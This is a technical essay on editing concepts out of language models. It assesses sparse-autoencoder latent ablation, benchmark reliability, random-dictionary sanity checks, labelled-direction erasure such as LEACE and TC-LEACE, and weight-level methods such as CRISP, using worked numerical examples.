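With 10 latents, SCR mostly ranked better SAEs higher, but it placed the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500, it tended to rank better SAEs lower. A likely reason is that the test ablates a fixed number of latents. If one latent carries the whole unwanted signal, ablating nine others can only add damage, and ablating 499 others can add much more. Someone comparing dictionaries for a real edit should choose the number of latents separately for each one.

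TPP's results are harder to interpret. On synthetic data, TPP tracked quality only when many latents were ablated, but at those settings its score fell as real SAEs trained. The audit recommends avoiding both scores. The audit couldn't check RAVEL on synthetic data because RAVEL needs a real language model with facts to change.

Synthetic data has limits. Every feature is a straight line by construction, and nobody knows how deep the trees in a real model are or how strongly its features correlate. The correlation for SCR with 10 latents also varied with the details of the data, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across four versions, although three of those versions had only five trained SAEs each.

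All three editing scores did detect a badly broken dictionary. When the audit shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE and left its encoder alone, SCR and TPP fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The score for how well a language model can describe the latents stayed at 0.79, because a description depends only on when a latent fires, which the shuffle didn't change.

#### What the audit changes about dictionary size

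SAEBench's finding that larger dictionaries usually do worse on SCR is not just noise. The audit ran the same test on two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer:

| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |

The gap is more than twice the smallest reliable difference at 10 and 20 latents, but it disappears at 100. Feature splitting would produce this pattern. However, SCR no longer tracked quality on the synthetic data at 100 latents, so the result at 100 is weak evidence.

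It is still unclear whether SCR compares dictionary sizes fairly. The 35 synthetic SAEs all had 4,096 latents, so the audit tested how SCR ranks architectures and sparsity levels, but not how it ranks sizes. On RAVEL, the larger Gemma Scope SAE scored slightly higher than the smaller one, at 0.706 against 0.696.

The audit didn't examine the absorption rate or the unlearning score, so it gives no reason to doubt that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. The selectivity results for fictional authors used neither SCR nor TPP. Claims that one variant of an architecture slightly beats another are more doubtful. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, a different variant ranked first on SCR with 10 latents for each seed.

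### Would another dictionary give the same edit?

An edit could pass every test above and still depend on one training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

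By that standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its closest match in another run fired on something unrelated. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, and longer training increased the overlap.

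These figures compare directions. Li ablated the matched latents instead, in the image-model study mentioned earlier. The share of pairs with nearly the same effect depended on the model (DINOv2 or SigLIP), the layer and the dictionary size:

| Setting | Latents in each SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

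Li also matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random and, separately, shuffled the partners among trained latents. No pairs passed in either case, so the passes reflect real agreement between training runs.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. A cheaper check predicts the outcome better. It compares what the two latents add at the edited layer, where their relative squared difference is

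$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's threshold for a pass is 0.25. Two latents of equal strength with $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.8$ have a difference of 0.48 and fail, although their decoder directions are almost the same. On the images Li scored first, this rule mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting and took about 0.01 seconds per pair.

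Li fitted a weighted combination of all the other SAE's latents to test whether a missing latent had been split across several of them. This produced a good match for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting.

Neither study repeated a whole edit by selecting latents again for the same concept in each dictionary. Two dictionaries might remove a biography equally well using different latents. An editor can test this by retraining the dictionary, selecting latents again and repeating the edit. The effect of the edit matters more than whether individual latents match.

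### Can a random dictionary pass?

If random directions could produce the same scores, a good score would say little about what an SAE has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and kept part of each one random. The RAVEL scores for their BatchTopK SAEs were:

| SAE | RAVEL |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
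| Decoder directions kept near their random start | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. In the SAEs that matched full training, decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, so each could still include a learned part of length up to 0.6. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so a direction with that large a learned part could be far from random. SAEs with truly fixed decoder directions did clearly worse, scoring not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect could get.

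The random SAEs came closer on other measures. With a fixed random decoder, the single best latent for a concept classified it with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. In a dictionary this large, some latent will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which is a good reason to distrust an edit supported only by its latents activating on the right texts.

Good feature descriptions are no safer to rely on. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar description scores whether the underlying language model is trained or has random weights. Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores for SAEs on an untrained Pythia-1B than on the trained one, but they warn against reading much into this because the untrained model's probes were less accurate to begin with.

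Korznikov and colleagues also used synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the recovered features were common. The features were independent, unlike those in a real model. Still, an editor should expect a dictionary to miss the rare subtopics.

### Controls for a single edit

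A benchmark score describes a dictionary, so the edit needs its own controls. The simplest is to zero the same number of random latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, a study of a model that forecasts market volatility, proposes this kind of baseline because standard tests often measure an effect with nothing to compare it to. The random latents should fire about as often on the forget examples as the selected ones, since zeroing a latent that never fires there changes nothing. If the selected set were no better than random, it would remove more than each of 20 random sets only about 1 time in 21.

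Random latents may also fire more weakly, so another control should match the size of the edit. If the selected latents subtract $\Delta_t$ at token $t$ and the random ones subtract $\Delta'_t$, the editor multiplies the random edit by

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \Delta'_t \rVert^2}}$$

With totals of 900 and 9, $s$ is 10. The scaled edit is no longer a zero ablation, because it pushes the random latents well below zero. It shows how much forgetting comes from disturbing the model by that amount. For the novelist, the results might look like this invented example:

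| Edit | Private answers removed | Close neighbours disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 selected latents | 90% | 3% |
| 40 random latents | 1% | 1% |
| 40 random latents, scaled up | 24% | 22% |

The scaled edit harms private and neighbouring answers about equally, while editing the selected latents mostly harms the private ones. If the scaled edit had removed 85% of the private answers and disturbed few others, the choice of latents would hardly have mattered.

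The neighbours in the right-hand column should come from the specification. SAEBench's unlearning score lacks this control, because it checks for damage on the same mostly distant subjects that Khoriaty and colleagues used.

The specification already calls for varied questions about the removed facts. The editor should also leave some kinds of phrasing out when selecting latents and save them for the test. If the selection used direct questions, the test could use a sentence to complete, a question in another language, or a request for a short profile. The editor should score each kind separately, because an edit that works on 98% of direct questions but 40% of profiles has probably suppressed answers to direct questions rather than removed the facts.

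The editor should also repeat the whole procedure with at least three seeds. Varying the examples used for selection shows how much the choice of latents depends on the data. Retraining the dictionary, where the budget allows, shows how much that choice depends on a particular training run. The report should give the worst result as well as the average, since users will get only one version of the edit.

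#### Is the knowledge gone or only suppressed?

An ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off can recover everything it suppressed. A test should check whether someone can still recover the facts while the latents are held at zero.

A probe trained before the edit can miss information that the edit left behind. Suppose the model stores the novelist's home town along two directions, and the probe learned to read only one of them. Ablating that direction drops the probe's accuracy to chance, but a new probe trained on the edited activations finds the town along the other. SCR and TPP share this weakness because they train their classifiers before the ablation. The editor should train a new probe after the edit, preferably on a later layer, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

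Indirect questions can reveal facts that direct questions miss. The model might fail to name the town but still choose it from four options, complete its name from the first letter, or correctly say which of two writers lives nearer the sea.

A harder test is to fine-tune the edited model briefly on half of the private facts, with the latents still at zero, and then ask it about the other half. If it answers correctly again, the edit had only made those facts harder to retrieve. A model that was never trained on facts about the novelist should go through the same fine-tuning as a control, because some of the held-out facts may be easy to guess from the others.

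### Signs of a wrong boundary and how to repair it

When an edit fails, the pattern of its errors usually points to the cause. Before changing anything, the editor should sort the errors by subtopic and by wording, including both the private answers the model still gives and the neighbouring answers the edit disturbed.

| Sign | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness is high, but damage clusters in one neighbouring subject | The boundary is too broad | Drop or partly suppress the latents that also fire on that subject, or look for narrower ones in a larger dictionary |
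| One subtopic survives, and latents specific to it still fire | The boundary is too narrow | Rank the remaining latents on that subtopic alone and add the best, or try a smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE |
| Certain words or names survive, the main latent is silent on them, and a latent for something else carries the concept's direction | Another latent has absorbed the concept | Subtract only the concept's direction from that latent, and only where the concept is present |
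| A neighbour's probe falls below its normal level on inputs where the neighbour is absent | The selected latent mixes in the neighbour (hedging) | Use a dictionary with more latents, then check it for absorption |
| Survivors share no pattern, and most of the concept's direction lies in the reconstruction error | The dictionary doesn't represent part of the concept | Change the dictionary or the method, because no ablation of its latents can help |

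A narrow boundary and an absorbed concept are easy to confuse, since both leave a cluster of questions the model still answers after the edit. With a narrow boundary, the model still answers the health questions because a latent for the novelist's illness is active. That latent belongs to the concept, so the editor can zero it. With an absorbed concept, a latent for something else, such as a particular hospital, also encodes facts about her, and zeroing it would damage the model's answers about the hospital.

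An edit can be both too narrow and too broad, as when it misses the novelist's health and also damages knowledge of other writers. Turning all the latents up or down together would fix one problem and worsen the other, so each needs its own repair.

Once the editor has changed the latents in response to the third set of examples, a good score on that set is weaker evidence than before, because the editor used those examples to help choose the edit. The editor should write some new questions, with new phrasings, for each round of repairs.

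## When a labelled direction or a weight edit serves better

Some failed edits cannot be fixed using the dictionary, because none of its latents represents the missing part of the concept. An editor can instead compute a direction for the concept from the labelled examples already in the specification, without an SAE. If the company plans to publish the model, it may also need to edit the weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the ablation.

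### Removing the difference between two averages

The simplest labelled direction is the difference in means. The editor runs the model on examples with the concept and examples without it, averages the activation vectors in each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

To remove the concept, the editor deletes each vector's component along $\delta$, measured from the overall average $\mu$:

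$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top (x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\delta}\,\delta$$

The two sets now have the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. A linear classifier's average score on a set is its score at the set's average point, so every linear classifier now has the same average score on both sets.

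LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept it is

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Both edits subtract a multiple of $\delta$, but they choose different multiples.

Suppose the activations have two entries, both zero on average, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The concept shifts only the first entry, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. For the vector $(3, 2)$, plain projection gives $(0, 2)$ and LEACE gives $(2, 2)$. LEACE keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second. A linear classifier can't use that part to detect the concept, because the second entry has the same average in both sets. The average squared change is 2 for projection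 and 1 for LEACE. If the entries were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the two edits would be the same, as *MidSteer* (2026) shows for projecting out a steering direction.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the examples used to compute the edit. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and a language model's later layers could act as one. Those layers may also pick up the concept again from other tokens. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which edits the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, computes a new edit there, and repeats this through the rest of the model.

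In *LEACE*, scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between activation entries raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90). Both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, so much of the older method's damage was probably unnecessary. Part of speech is a very broad concept, and *LEACE* leaves tests on narrower concepts to later work. One person's biography would be one of these narrower concepts.

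A projection also acts on every input, moving any vector whose component along $\delta$ differs from the average, whether or not the text concerns the target, whereas zeroing a latent has an effect only where the latent is active.

### The labels set the boundary

A labelled direction avoids feature splitting and absorption because it doesn't use a learned dictionary. The word "short" counts towards the average for "starts with S" like any other S word. The choice of examples now determines whether related concepts are grouped together or separated, and it is easy to overlook that this is a decision.

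Suppose 90% of the examples of private facts concern the novelist's address and 10% her health, and the model represents these subtopics with perpendicular directions $a$ and $h$ of length 1. If the comparison examples average zero, the pooled direction is $\delta = 0.9a + 0.1h$. Projecting it out has these effects:

| Example | What remains |
|---|---|
| Address, $a$ | $0.01a - 0.11h$ |
| Health, $h$ | $0.99h - 0.11a$ |

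The private and comparison sets have equal averages, so the guarantee holds for the label "private", but almost all the information about her health remains. With separate labels for the subtopics, LEACE would remove two directions. In general, LEACE removes at most one fewer direction than there are classes.

Labels can also make the edit too broad. If every private example names the novelist and no comparison example does, $\delta$ will partly represent the novelist herself, and removing it could damage the model's knowledge of her novels' plots. The comparison set should include questions about those plots. This problem is similar to hedging, but the editor can correct it by changing the examples.

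Balanced examples can't always solve the problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. They wanted to hide the tube and keep the diagnosis. Suppose an edit succeeds within each diagnosis, so that patients with and without a tube have the same average: $m_1$ for a collapsed lung and $m_0$ otherwise. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of tube patients who have a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ the share among the others. Hiding the tube across all patients would also require

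$$\pi_1 m_1 + (1-\pi_1)\,m_0 = \pi_0 m_1 + (1-\pi_0)\,m_0$$

which simplifies to $(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)=0$. Since the shares differ, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and then no linear classifier can read the diagnosis.

Ordinary LEACE equalises the averages across all patients, so it must either erase the diagnosis or leave the tube readable among patients who share a diagnosis. In the experiments, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE, even though a test across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A variant called TC-LEACE removes the differences within each diagnosis. It restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier of the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, with about as much leakage within each group. He et al. tested only image models, but the algebra applies to any activations.

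Someone editing a model has to choose between hiding a concept everywhere and hiding only what the retained information doesn't already imply. For example, if an edit hides age but lets the model's output describe someone as a retired judge, readers can still infer something about that person's age.

### Three negative results for SAEs

Three studies from 2025 found that simple methods using labels beat SAEs. They tested detection and steering, so they bear only indirectly on removal.

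*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods that used labels had 144 examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

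| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labels to choose the latent closed most of the gap in detection, so the dictionary often had a suitable latent but the published descriptions pointed to the wrong one. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but the weakest steering method here, which is another reason to test an edit directly.

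*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe improves classification. For each of 113 tasks, the team chose the best method on validation data and scored it on test data, once with SAE probes available and once without. With plenty of data, the team chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when there were few examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

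These tasks later became part of SAEBench, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rates the SAEBench score for them as the most dependable of those it audits. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, probes limited to one latent averaged 76% accuracy, and probes with five averaged 80%. A single latent is often an incomplete detector, even when it is chosen using labels.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, and a probe on about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower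 priority.

In one control, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the full activations. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error, so ablating SAE features would not remove it.

#### Evidence about removal

The evidence on removal is thinner. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Farrell and colleagues clamped biology latents and found this less effective than existing unlearning methods. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' labelled directions for names and word order also passed a removal test, in which taking them out removed the behaviour that depended on them. They add that SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test in that study. But Makelov and colleagues took the attributes from earlier research on how the model performs this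 one task, and few editors will know their target that well.

#### A reply from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do. They relabelled latents in Gemma-2-9B using tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept latents whose firing matched a tag and that affected the output when amplified, and chose the best steering strength for each. On several of the 11 forums, steering came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

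This is good evidence that some latents steer well and that the published descriptions were part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that an editor can find a latent for a given concept, because the method keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. AxBench is closer to an editor's position because it starts with a description and requires matching text, but its concepts also came from descriptions of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

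### When nobody knows what to label

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer an explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. In detection, steering and unlearning, a person has already named the concept, and many methods can work from that name. SAEs have done better when researchers are trying to discover the concept, for example when they ask what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. *Position* adds that SAE results on named concepts are improving too.

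A labelled direction or a weight edit usually serves better when the editor has a complete specification. But a specification may leave out subtopics, and labels may not separate the target from what should stay. In SHIFT's biased training data, the gender and profession labels were identical, so difference in means or LEACE would have computed the same direction for both. People could still tell gender and profession apart by reading the latents.

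The advantage over simpler methods may be small even here. Deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT on that task. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether the prompts ended in brackets, but think they could have found this without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues matched several such discoveries with ordinary probes.

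An editor can also use the two approaches one after the other. Reading the latents that fire on the forget set may reveal a subtopic missing from the specification, such as the novelist's lawsuits. The editor can then write examples of that subtopic and remove a labelled direction, so the edit does not depend on how the dictionary divided the subject.

### Edits that stay in the weights

LEACE has a convenient property for a published model, because it only multiplies the activations by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant $b$. If the edit sits directly before a weight matrix $A$, then

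$$A(Px + b) = (AP)\,x + Ab$$

The company can store $AP$ in place of $A$ and add $Ab$ to the layer's constant. The model then needs no extra step when it runs, but the company must make this change for every matrix that takes the edited activations as input. It can't fold the zeroing of a latent into the weights this way, because the subtraction depends on whether the latent fires.

#### Training the model to keep latents quiet

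Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use latents to guide a change to the weights:

1. They find the latents that fire on many more tokens of the target texts than of the retain texts, and keep those whose total activation is also much higher on the target texts.
2. They fine-tune the model with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weight matrices. One part of the loss pushes down the chosen latents' activations on target texts, along with the average activation of all latents.
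3. A second part keeps the activations on retain texts close to those of the original model, and a third does the same for a few sentences near the target subject, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions and on school and college biology. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods that change the weights without using an SAE.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: hazardous | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary | Gemma-2-2B: hazardous | Gemma-2-2B: ordinary |
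|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 68.3% | 76.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 27.8% | 40.5% |

CRISP's completeness is 86% in Llama and 85% in Gemma, counting 25% accuracy as guessing. RMU and ELM removed slightly more of the target knowledge from Gemma but did much more damage to ordinary biology knowledge. This is some of the best evidence for using latents in an edit, because the questions the model should still answer are close to the target. However, the edit also reduced Llama's fluency on the subject from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

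Splitting also affects CRISP. If a concept is split across 20 latents and CRISP selects 16, the loss pushes the other four down only as part of the average over all latents. Training can also lower the loss by moving information to where the chosen encoders don't detect it, including the reconstruction error. Fine-tuning might still weaken the unselected latents enough, since they share weights with the rest, but the editor would have to test this. The company should also merge the LoRA additions into the weights, because a separate file is easy to leave out.

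#### Scaling weights along a latent's direction

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the last layer of image classifiers without further training. To suppress a latent whose decoder direction has entries $c_j$, the method changes each weight $w_{ij}$ from activation entry $j$ to class $i$ to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha\lvert c_j\rvert)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppressing a "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. Steering with the same latent had a similar result, and so did ROME, which changes a weight matrix using a single example.

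The edit works on single activation entries, which brings back the problem of polysemantic neurons. Suppose the latent's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, a class has weights $(2, 1)$ and $\alpha$ is 1. The new weights are $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the latent's contribution to the class falls from 2.0 to 0.64. But the contribution of a property with the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ also falls, from 1.0 to 0.52, even on images where the latent is inactive.

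Broad latents also cause problems. Flovik found a tower latent that fired on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing this latent lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, barely changed it on churches, and slightly raised it on chainsaws.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition aims to split a model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. A typical component is a rank-one matrix, $uv^\top$, which reads the activation along $v$ and writes along $u$. An editor could in principle make a permanent edit by subtracting the components that the model uses for a concept.

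Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), described by Shi and colleagues, may reduce splitting. Researchers applied it to a language model with about 67 million parameters and varied the number of available components from half to four times the main setting. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

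According to its developers, a strict rule in VPD's training discourages splitting components too narrowly. On each input, the method marks some components as unimportant, and the output should stay the same whichever of those it removes or keeps. Suppose a component for weekdays split into seven, one for each day. On text about Monday, the other six would count as unimportant, but keeping any of them could distort the output. The rule therefore penalises narrow components that are harmless only when removed.

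The trained model doesn't fully follow the rule, since a search of 320 steps still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. A mechanism that spans several layers also consists of many components, and someone still has to decide which belong together. The stable count doesn't show that removing some components would remove a named concept. So far, Shi and colleagues have reported demonstrations only on models of up to about 100 million parameters, far smaller than those most editors work with.

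### Choosing the unit

The table gives a starting point for each kind of target, and the completed edit needs the same tests whichever unit the editor picks.

| Kind of target | Labels available | Permanence needed | Unit to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad property, such as grammatical gender | Many, including close neighbours | None | One labelled direction, removed with LEACE |
| One broad property in a published model | Many, including close neighbours | Must stay in the weights | The same direction, folded into the weight matrices |
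| Several distinct subtopics | Enough for each subtopic | Either | One labelled direction per subtopic, removed together |
| A property closely tied to something worth keeping | Labels for both | Either | Directions computed within each retained group, as in TC-LEACE |
| A narrow concept that few inputs contain | A modest set | None | Latents, which leave inputs alone where they are silent |
| A cue that nobody has named, or that the labels can't separate | None, or biased ones | None | Latents that people have read and judged, then labelled directions if new examples allow |
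| A body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology | Forget and retain texts | Must stay in the weights | Fine-tuning guided by latents, compared with an unlearning method that uses no SAE |
| A mechanism in a small research model | None | Must stay in the weights | Weight components, as an experiment |
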